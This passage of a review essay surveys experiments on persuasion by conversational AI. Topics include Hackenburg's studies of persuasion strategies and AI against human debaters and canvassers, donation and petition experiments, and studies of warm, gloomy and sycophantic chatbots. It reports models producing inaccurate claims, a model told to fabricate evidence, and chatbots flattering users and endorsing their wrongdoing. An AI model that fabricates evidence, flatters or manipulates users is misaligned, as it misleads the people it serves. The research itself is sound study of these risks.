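The first project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Most talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

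Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as it could. The information instruction was to lead with facts the user probably didn't know and to cite studies and experts. The deep canvassing instruction was to ask open-ended questions first and help the user feel "heard, understood, and validated", and only then to offer evidence or anecdotes. The moral reframing instruction was to find out what the user valued and present the policy as a way to uphold it.

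The table compares the other seven instructions with the plain one. The effects on opinion combine all three experiments. The other columns come from the third experiment, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

| Instruction | Effect compared with plain instruction (pp) | Factual claims per conversation | Messages sent by the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | +2.29 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| Free mix of all strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
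| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Plain | 0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

The AI moved opinions by 8.3 points with the plain instruction, 10.6 with the information instruction, and about 6.8 with deep canvassing. Deep canvassing, the most sympathetic version, changed minds less than any other. It did worst in the third experiment, where it moved opinions 3.5 points less than the plain instruction.

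The number of claims may explain most of this. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. In the third experiment, the information version made 19.4 more claims per conversation than the deep canvassing version. At that rate, the expected gap in persuasion is 5.8 points, close to the actual gap of 6.3. This isn't an independent check, because the rate comes partly from the same conversations, but it suggests that the AI's sympathetic manner made little difference.

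The deep canvassing AI gave fewer facts in order to listen, so the experiment can't show that listening is useless. A fairer test would have the AI listen while still making the same 20 or so claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that these strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance if people see AI as less empathetic. The storytelling AI was at a further disadvantage because it was told to describe someone it had recently talked to online and had to invent that person, whereas a canvasser can talk about someone she really knows.

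Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet conversations averaged seven. Users sent an average of 6.7 messages to the deep canvassing AI and 5.4 to the information AI. People may stay longer with a good listener, but the difference may also arise because questions prompt replies and an AI that starts with them takes more exchanges to reach its argument. Message counts also don't show how much time people spent. Whatever the reason for the extra messages, they didn't make up for the deep canvassing AI's lack of facts.

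Likeability may have mattered more in another part of the project. The researchers trained a model to predict which reply would change a user's opinion most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points of persuasion for two versions of Llama, an open model made by Meta. The chosen replies contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation, worth about 0.35 points at the rate above. Users also said they had learned more, so the claims may have been better too. The predictor was clearly selecting for more than the number of claims, and a pleasant manner could have been part of that.

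### More claims, more errors

The information instruction made the models more persuasive but less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information instruction and 78% with the others. For GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, it was 72% with the information instruction and 82% with the others, and for Grok-3 it was 45% and 73%.

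The AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would help, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. By contrast, the AI that argued for conspiracy theories in an experiment lost much of its influence when it had to stick to the truth. There is usually some good evidence for a policy, but much less for a conspiracy theory.

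### People who should be better at charm

Facts may work best only because language models are poor listeners and have no stories of their own, problems that skilled people don't have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. These participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

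In the first three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policies, and the AI systems used the information strategy from the earlier project. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which positions everyone would argue. They had about eight hours of paid research time, and the best persuader among them won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
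| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also converted more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

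Some of the 275 people in the first two experiments must have been much more charming than others, yet none was convincingly more persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of people's persuasiveness within each group was typically only about 0.7 points. If that's right, someone two standard deviations above average would change opinions by just 1.4 points more. Differences in charm, intelligence and knowledge of the subject would then have little effect on persuasion within a group, at least when strangers are typing to each other.

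In 71% of conversations, the persuaders reported relying less on facts than on telling stories, appealing to the partner's values, or asking questions and listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than they were. Since persuaders chose their own approach, they may have listened most patiently to the people who seemed hardest to convince.

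Facts gave the human persuaders no clear advantage either, perhaps because a strategy based on facts needs more of them than a person can type. The debaters wrote only 54 words per message, which left little room for evidence.

The researchers coached 43 of the debaters to test whether they could improve. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters practiced against the AI, saw how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

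### An AI that types like a person

The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made another version write and respond at roughly a debater's pace. It waited an average of 92 seconds before replying and wrote 55 words at a time. The models didn't reliably keep to length limits, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. For example, if the target average was 54 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 60, they would ask for 48 in the second half.

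The slower AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

People's ratings of their partner changed as well:

| Statement about the partner or conversation | Slower AI compared with unrestricted AI (points out of 100) |
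| --- | --- |
| Made strong arguments | −11.8 |
| I learned a lot | −11.8 |
| I felt understood | −6.8 |
| It was enjoyable | −6.4 |
| Seemed human | +7.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limit mainly took away information, since the two ratings about information fell most. That is reasonable, but people also found the less persuasive AI less enjoyable and felt less understood by it. The ratings alone can't rule out that losing rapport also made the AI less persuasive.

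These results show that what a persuader says affects how people judge its manner. Nobody told the slower AI to be less considerate. A person who raises a worry about hospital waiting times may feel understood after getting 300 detailed words on exactly that worry. They may feel less understood if the answer is shorter and arrives a minute and a half later. This makes it hard to use ratings of warmth or empathy to argue that warmth persuades.

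Participants gave the slower AI lower ratings but didn't leave it earlier. They stayed for 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI, even though the slower one kept them waiting for nearly ten minutes in total. Conversations with the coached debaters, who were about as slow, lasted only 4.7 exchanges. Participants could leave after the second exchange, so this is some evidence that a less enjoyable persuader doesn't lose its audience, but it isn't strong evidence because they were paid about £12 an hour.

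#### Is it all a matter of claims?

Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the AI was slowed down, it made 12 claims instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. But the coached debaters don't quite fit this pattern. Their reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made about 4.6 claims per conversation. That is well under half as many as the slower AI made, yet they were just as persuasive.

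People may have made up for making fewer claims, perhaps by choosing better arguments, seeming human or being more likable. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared people with all the AI versions at an equal number of claims, people were ahead by 1.4 points, which could be chance (p = .07). Without the slower AI, people were behind by 0.9 points, which could also be chance. Any human advantage is therefore small, and the experiment doesn't identify its source.

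It is also unclear why claims persuade. People may weigh each one, or having more claims may make them more likely to come across one that matters to them. They may also take a long list of facts as a sign that the case is strong, which would make the list a cue like those in the two-path theories. This last possibility has some support. People's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of .05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people's sense of having learned a lot. An AI that seems well informed may therefore persuade partly through trust, even if it never says anything friendly.

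#### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone from the policy experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 people replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero and 1.5 points below the AI's.

The AI's effect on opinions didn't fade faster than the human one. It kept 14% of its original size, compared with 5% for the human effect, although both shares are imprecise. Faster fading would have fit the idea that the AI reduced counterarguing through speed, without needing charm. Its long messages arrived instantly, which could have given people little time to object, and Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions fade faster when people haven't thought much about the arguments.

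In the earlier project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A chatbot that made a strong case only once would therefore lose most of its influence. A likable chatbot could renew its influence before it disappeared, because people would want to talk to it again. Neither project tested whether repeated conversations on the same subject maintain the effect.

### Raising money for Save the Children

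People can change their opinion on a survey without giving up any money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

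People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had talked about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something (by 6.0 percentage points), but its larger advantage was in how much donors gave.

People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professionals. Several features of the experiment count against the conclusion that people gave because the AI was nice to them.

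Hackenburg and colleagues asked people 14 questions about tactics that might lead them to donate, such as stirring up emotion or getting them to commit in small steps, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. Its largest lead, 15.0 points, was on helping people form a concrete plan to give, which it had not been instructed to do. It led by 10.3 points on explaining what donations achieve, its assigned tactic. The researchers note that people may have been reporting a general sense that their partner had convinced them. That impression could also have raised the ratings for empathy.

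Giving could also make people think better of whoever asked. A man who has decided to donate 80 pence of his £1 would rather believe that a thoughtful partner moved him than that a pushy one wore him down. Good answers could also separately cause both the donation and the better opinion, by giving him a reason to donate and making him feel that his partner had listened. In the policy experiment, limiting the length and speed of the AI's answers was enough to make people feel less understood, which shows how this might happen.

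To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the persuader's manner at random. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) did this with 360 people and eight donation chatbots with different personalities. People who trusted their chatbot more were more likely to give. But people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and, if anything, gave more after talking to them.

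The canvassers also had to work in an unfamiliar way, typing without the help of voice or facial expression. The chat program stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers who rely on rapport may lose more from these limits than debaters who rely on arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better face to face, but point out that good listening didn't help in Santoro's video conversations.

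Enjoying the conversation more didn't make people noticeably more likely to finish the study. Only 3.5% of participants left before the donation decision, and the groups didn't differ significantly. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

### Signing a petition

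The third project gives more reason to doubt that findings about opinions also hold for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the welfare of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate site and agree to receive the organization's emails. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

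The second experiment compared eight strategies. One gave people facts about the issue. Another, called implementation intentions, got them to plan when and how they would sign. A third, commitment escalation, led them from stating a shared value to making an explicit promise. One strategy combined the other seven.

| Strategy | Increase in signing (pp) |
| --- | --- |
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
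| Implementation intentions | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Facts increased support for the petition the most and signing the least, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points, a large effect. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that left people feeling they had learned more also tended to change opinions more (correlations of .87 and .85), but they didn't tend to increase signing more (−.15 and −.16).

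The versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and .18 across the eight strategies in the second. These estimates are rough because there were so few versions to compare, and the second is compatible with anything from about −.6 to .8. But they rule out a near-perfect match, which researchers assume when they use opinions as a substitute for actions.

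Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had. The same difference matters for the woman with the heat pump. If her neighbor thinks heat pumps don't work in winter, her figures may help. If he has wanted one for two years but keeps putting off calling the installer, more figures won't do much, and she would do better to ask which day he'll call.

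### What a likable AI could still do

None of the eight petition strategies varied how pleasant the AI was. The closest was identity labeling, in which the AI encouraged people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts on their values. This resembles a compliment, and it was less effective than making plans or commitments. But the AI praised a quality chosen to fit the request, so the result is weak evidence about flattery or friendliness in general.

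All eight strategies for getting people to sign worked, and the best was less than one and a half times as effective as the worst. The difference was small even though there is reason to expect manner to matter more for signing than for opinions, since a person can sign to be polite without changing her mind, and people who already agree don't need more evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants to talk to the AI, suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to encounter and engage with it at all, rather than finding the right technique.

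A persuader's total effect is the share of people who listen multiplied by the average change among listeners. The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 points and the factual one by 16.2. An AI that was only as effective as the factual strategy would match the combined strategy's total effect if 46% more people agreed to talk to it (23.7 ÷ 16.2 = 1.46). If 5 in 100 people would normally stop to chat, 7.3 in 100 would have to stop for the AI.

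For opinions, the AI would need a slightly larger increase in audience. The information instruction moved people 10.6 points and deep canvassing about 6.8, so an AI that listened as deep canvassers do would need to reach 56% more people to have the same total effect. Warmth might reduce the effect on each listener, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found for an AI assistant that was warmer but otherwise the same. It could still increase the total effect if it attracted enough extra listeners, but none of Hackenburg's three projects tested whether it would.

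## Warm, gloomy and flattering chatbots that argue a case

Hackenburg's experiments compared whole strategies, so an AI that listened more also gave fewer facts. Other researchers have tried to separate an AI's manner from its arguments. One team analyzed transcripts, while several others told chatbots how warm, gloomy or flattering to be.

### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most then spoke aloud for about ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could interrupt as they would a person. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the AI. Everyone then answered the question again.

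Nobody told the AI to persuade. Two versions were told to hold a position if it was tenable, and the third had no assigned position. The researchers randomly assigned people to the versions.

| AI's position | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI offered new evidence | AI addressed the person's own reasons | Sycophantic conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" | 98% | 85% | 87.4% |
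| Too far | 0.38 toward "too far" | 88% | 52% | 86.9% |
| None assigned | 0.37 toward "not far enough" | 73% | 74% | 98.2% |

The AI moved people toward whichever position it was assigned, but it moved them furthest toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough. It also moved them toward that view when it had no assigned position. If it had agreed with everyone, supporters of feminism would have become more supportive and critics more critical, and the two changes would have tended to cancel out in the average. GPT-4o's default answers therefore seem to have favored the view that feminism has not gone far enough.

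### What the AI argued and how it managed the conversation

Frantzi and colleagues distinguish what the AI argued from how it managed the conversation. Suppose a man says quotas for women on company boards are unfair. The AI can argue with him by citing research on how boards choose their members, and it can manage the conversation by calling his concern thoughtful, hedging its reply or changing the subject.

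The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label both kinds of behavior in the 452 transcripts. On a test set of 19 transcripts, its labels matched a human coder's about 92% of the time.

The AI argued less directly when its position was that feminism had gone too far. It hedged in 89% of those conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other versions, and changed the subject in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%. It addressed the reasons of 92% of the people who already agreed with it, but of only about a quarter of those who disagreed. This may explain why it persuaded people less. Frantzi and colleagues add that good arguments for that position may be scarcer. Evidence can't fully explain the results, though, because the AI with no assigned position offered new evidence least often and still moved people about as far.

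A conversation counted as sycophantic if the AI reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it, either by agreeing or by heavily softening its disagreement.

Sycophancy had no detectable relationship with opinion change. Among people with the same starting opinion and the same version of the AI, those who had a sycophantic conversation ended an estimated 0.05 points lower on the 0 to 10 opinion scale than those who didn't (p = .84). But people who had sycophantic conversations felt more in agreement with the AI, felt better afterward and found it more persuasive, much as Fogg and Nass's players thought better of a computer that praised them. The difference in felt agreement was 2.65 points, about two and a half times the gap between the AI that held "too far" and the one with no position.

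### Too few conversations without sycophancy

Frantzi and colleagues rightly describe these links as associations, not as evidence of cause. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, so the estimate for sycophancy is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44 points. An effect of sycophancy as large as the AI's whole effect when it argued "too far" (0.38 points) could have gone unnoticed.

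The opinion scale creates another problem. If sycophancy made the AI more persuasive whichever side it took, it would lower people's scores when the AI argued "not far enough" and raise them when it argued "too far". These effects would partly cancel out in a single estimate for all the versions.

The definition also combines friendliness with a failure to disagree. Friendliness may make people more willing to listen, but an AI that drops its argument to avoid conflict gives them less reason to change their minds. These effects could offset each other, leaving a measured effect close to zero even if friendliness helped.

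The link with good feelings isn't clearly causal either, because the AI was responding to what people said. Someone who already agrees with the AI gives it little to challenge and will probably enjoy the conversation anyway, while someone who argues angrily may get firmer replies and enjoy it less. Frantzi and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the feeling of agreement more when the AI took a side. That comparison depends on the unsycophantic conversations in which the AI took no side, and there were only about three of them.

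### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

People found the AI about equally persuasive whichever version they talked to, although its largest effect on their opinions was about two and a half times its smallest. The AI kept validating people and maintaining rapport even when it argued badly, so its manner gave them little sign that its arguments had become weaker.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a 9-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that argued against their ratings, and had neutral conversations about the rest with another chatbot. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two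 weeks later. Yet people rated the two chatbots as similarly likable and convincing.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because extreme ratings tend to become milder when people are asked again, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. The chatbot always argued for a move toward the other side of the scale, so that drift would look like persuasion. Ratings in the neutral conversations averaged about 5.5, near the middle, so downward drift from high ratings and upward drift from low ones could cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, similar ratings don't prove that people were unaware of the influence, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that wasn't arguing for anything.

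People can also feel more persuaded than they are. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted its arguments to signals from people's bodies. One participant, who already held a very strong opinion, said that the chatbot hadn't changed their mind, but "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid." Across the whole group, however, participants found the adaptive chatbot more persuasive, and their opinions also changed more when they used it. Ratings of persuasiveness therefore have some value, but they can't replace asking people for their opinion before and after.

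People may misjudge whether a chatbot agrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), some people whose chatbot disagreed with them didn't report that it had mostly disagreed. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone may have made the disagreement less obvious. Politeness could help a persuader by keeping people from feeling attacked, but it may also lead them to miss the persuader's point.

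### A warm assistant and a flood barrier

*Personalized to Persuade* assigned the AI's manner at random. The 407 participants, all from the UK, read about an invented city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which always used the same prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

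The warm versions of the assistant praised people's questions and used emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from a person's job, studies or hobbies. For example, a hospital worker might read that the barrier's sensors were like a patient monitor.

The plain assistant, which was neither warm nor tailored, was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less effective at lowering people's confidence in the experts. Adding both made it 3.6 points less effective, a difference that could be due to chance.

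The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have made people suspect that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. That is plausible, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The praise may also have sounded hollow, because the researchers had given participants a set of questions to ask. If the woman with the heat pump handed her neighbor a list of questions and then congratulated him on each one, he might suspect her motives. But suspicion doesn't explain why combining warmth with tailoring did so little harm. The researchers think personal references may have seemed natural from a warm assistant and out of place from a neutral one.

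Tailoring also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding any argument. After the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor tailoring alone had a significant effect, although the benefit of combining them remained. The original effects only just reached significance (p = .031 and .033). They were also smaller than the study could reliably detect, and significant results of that kind tend to exaggerate the true effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warmth doesn't help much than that it does harm.

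Neither feature changed people's trust in the assistant, and the study detected no effect on their decisions. Whatever the assistant's manner, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

*Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which people debated one chatbot that imitated their writing style and another that wrote differently. Participants trusted the imitator more, but the other chatbot changed their opinions more, though neither difference was statistically significant.

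### Gloomy fundraisers

A persuader can be unpleasant to talk to without being rude. Genç and colleagues built chatbots that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants spent three minutes with one of the eight versions, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Because the money was virtual, donating cost them nothing.

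Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37 points, and people felt worse after talking to the pessimistic chatbots. The evidence that these chatbots still raised more money is weak. The difference in donations between the optimistic and pessimistic chatbots was small and borderline significant (p = .05), and donations didn't differ significantly across all eight chatbots (p = .07).

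The same data show that correlations can mislead. Among participants, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. If those links were causal and nothing else mattered, pessimism would have reduced donations by about €0.55 (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92). But donations didn't fall, and may have risen. One possible explanation for the correlations is that generous people, or people who already cared about animals, thought better of any chatbot that asked for their help.

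Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve the bad mood the pessimistic chatbots had put them in, though they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the chatbots gave people different information. The pessimistic ones had instructions to focus on loss and death and never to mention hope, while the optimistic ones told success stories. A charity seems to need money more if animals are dying than if its projects are going well. Because the experiment varied part of the argument along with the tone, it can't show that gloominess itself raises money.

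### Praise with and without agreement

Sycophantic chatbots usually both praise people and agree with them. Sun and Wang (2025) separated the two behaviors in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. In their experiment, 224 people in the US discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and it either adopted their opinion or continued to present both sides.

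The table shows how authentic each version seemed, on a 7-point scale.

| Tone | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less authentic. This fits Edward Jones's idea that a skilled flatterer disagrees now and then. Among people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed skepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who got agreement without praise thought the chatbot agreed because he was "making good points", not because of its programming.

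Sun and Wang conclude that praise combined with agreement reduces trust, but their evidence is indirect. The difference they measured was in authenticity, which they then linked to trust through a statistical analysis. The praise was also hard to notice. People rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report that gap as significant, but their standard errors imply that it could easily be due to chance.

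Agreement also made people less annoyed and less inclined to look for flaws in what the chatbot wrote. A persuader wants people to counterargue less, but these people had little to argue against because the chatbot was repeating their own view. Sun and Wang didn't test whether agreement on one subject makes people easier to persuade on another.

### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examines which qualities make people trust a chatbot, which the experiments above don't show. In the study, 115 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working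 out what someone thinks or feels) and its affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, and each person tried all nine combinations of the two qualities varied in their group.

| Quality, from minimal to maximal | Change in trust (7-point scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Competence | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | No significant change |

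Competence mattered almost four times as much as warmth. The comparison is reasonably fair, because people noticed both changes about equally. Between the extremes, their ratings rose by 2.97 points for competence and 2.83 for warmth. Trying so many versions in a row may have made the differences more obvious than they would be in ordinary use.

The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret. Instructions to show more of it raised people's ratings of the chatbot's cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, but their ratings of its competence by 0.80. People may have trusted these versions more because they seemed capable, not because they seemed understanding. Affective empathy was easier to notice and made people feel closer to the chatbot, but it didn't increase trust. An AI that writes "that must have been so hard" may therefore become more likeable without seeming more reliable.

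Competent chatbots also seemed 0.86 points warmer, although their instructions about warmth hadn't changed. Useful answers may come across as considerate, as the ratings of Hackenburg's slower AI also suggested.

Kadambi and colleagues didn't measure persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the assistant's manner changed how much it persuaded people without changing how much they trusted it, though a trusted chatbot might still persuade people more easily.

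### Comparing like with like

Differences in design explain why these experiments seem to contradict one another. *Sycophancy* is a particularly confusing label. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement, and a chatbot can show one without the others.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | How people saw the chatbot | What people thought or did |
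| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frantzi and colleagues | The AI's position, not its manner | Found all versions about equally persuasive | Moved toward the AI's position |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Praise with emojis; tailoring | No detectable change in trust | Either feature alone reduced persuasion; decisions didn't change |
| Genç and colleagues | Optimism, authority and reasoning style | Trusted pessimists less | May have given pessimists more virtual money |
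| Sun and Wang | Praise; agreement | Found praise with agreement less authentic | No significant overall change in opinion |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth and competence; two kinds of empathy | Trust rose mainly with competence | Not measured |

Warmth increased trust in Kadambi's experiment but not in *Personalized to Persuade*, probably because the chatbots started from different levels of warmth. In Kadambi's experiment, almost all the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people already rated the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, which left less room for praise and emojis to raise it. Most commercial chatbots are friendly by default, which suggests that making them friendlier would do little for trust.

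Agreeing with users also has mixed effects, which depend largely on whether people can tell that the chatbot is wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, a model that agreed with users about false statements lost their trust. People can't check matters of opinion in the same way, and neutral agreement made Sun and Wang's chatbot seem more authentic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic AI more in personal disputes.

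In a larger project than Frantzi's, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and his colleagues randomly assigned 3,285 people to different chatbots across three experiments. One chatbot validated people's political views, one challenged them and one had no special instructions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. As the title of Rathje's paper indicates, sycophancy made attitudes more extreme. This can be true even though Frantzi found no link between sycophancy and opinion change. Extremity can rise without any change in the average opinion, just as it fell among Itzchakov's students. Frantzi's analysis looked for movement toward one end of the scale, which is closer to what a campaigner wants.

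A chatbot's ordinary sycophancy may not be enough to make people more extreme. Human Progress reprints the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings. The AI flattered people and favored considerations that supported their initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved their choices away from those leanings. This may be because people already knew most of the arguments for their own side and learned more from the few opposing ones. Rathje's sycophantic chatbot had explicit instructions to validate people's beliefs and may have offered fewer opposing arguments.

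*Personalized to Persuade* and older research on flattery also measured different things, which helps reconcile their results. When Paolo Alberti complimented students, they thought better of him. The flood assistant praised people's questions to change their opinion of the experts, not of the assistant itself. Being liked helps most directly when persuaders ask people to choose them, as candidates and shops do.

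Most of these experiments provide little evidence on whether people talk longer with a persuader who has a pleasant manner. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) counted the exchanges in people's discussions with AI systems that were more or less sycophantic. People rated the most sycophantic version 4.47 out of 5 for respect and the objective version 3.66. But they had almost the same number of exchanges with each, an average of 3.28 with the most sycophantic version and 3.57 with the objective one. The discussions were about everyday tasks, and people with a task to finish may stop when they have their answer, however much they like the AI.

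## Chatbots that take the user's side in personal disputes

People also bring chatbots their own quarrels. Unlike in arguments about feminism or flood barriers, the user supplies all the facts and usually hopes to hear that she was right. Suppose the woman with the heat pump has fallen out with the man next door, who can't sleep when she runs it at night. She asks a chatbot whether she has done anything wrong. If it takes her side, she may become surer of herself and less willing to apologize. She may also trust the chatbot more and come back to it, which would give it more chances to influence her.

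Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon measured most of these effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

### How often models side with users

Cheng and colleagues first tested how readily 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorse what users have done. They used three sets of text:

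- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer, usually a popular comment from the online forum Reddit
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community that judges who is at fault in a dispute, all by people whom the community had found to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as lying about having sent some documents

They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". A table in the 2025 preprint shows that this is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase such as a rise from 40% to about 60%. Among answers that took a clear position on the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models did so 77% to 94% of the time, or 87% on average. The gap is 48 points, which means the models endorsed users more than twice as often.

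The figure of 49 is apparently the average of the figures for the three sets, 48, 51 and 47. Only the first is a real comparison with people. For the second set, the forum posts, the human figure is zero because the researchers chose posts whose authors the community had blamed. A model that guessed at random would side with half of those authors, so the models' 51% could reflect poor judgment as much as sycophancy. The third set, the harmful statements, had no human answers.

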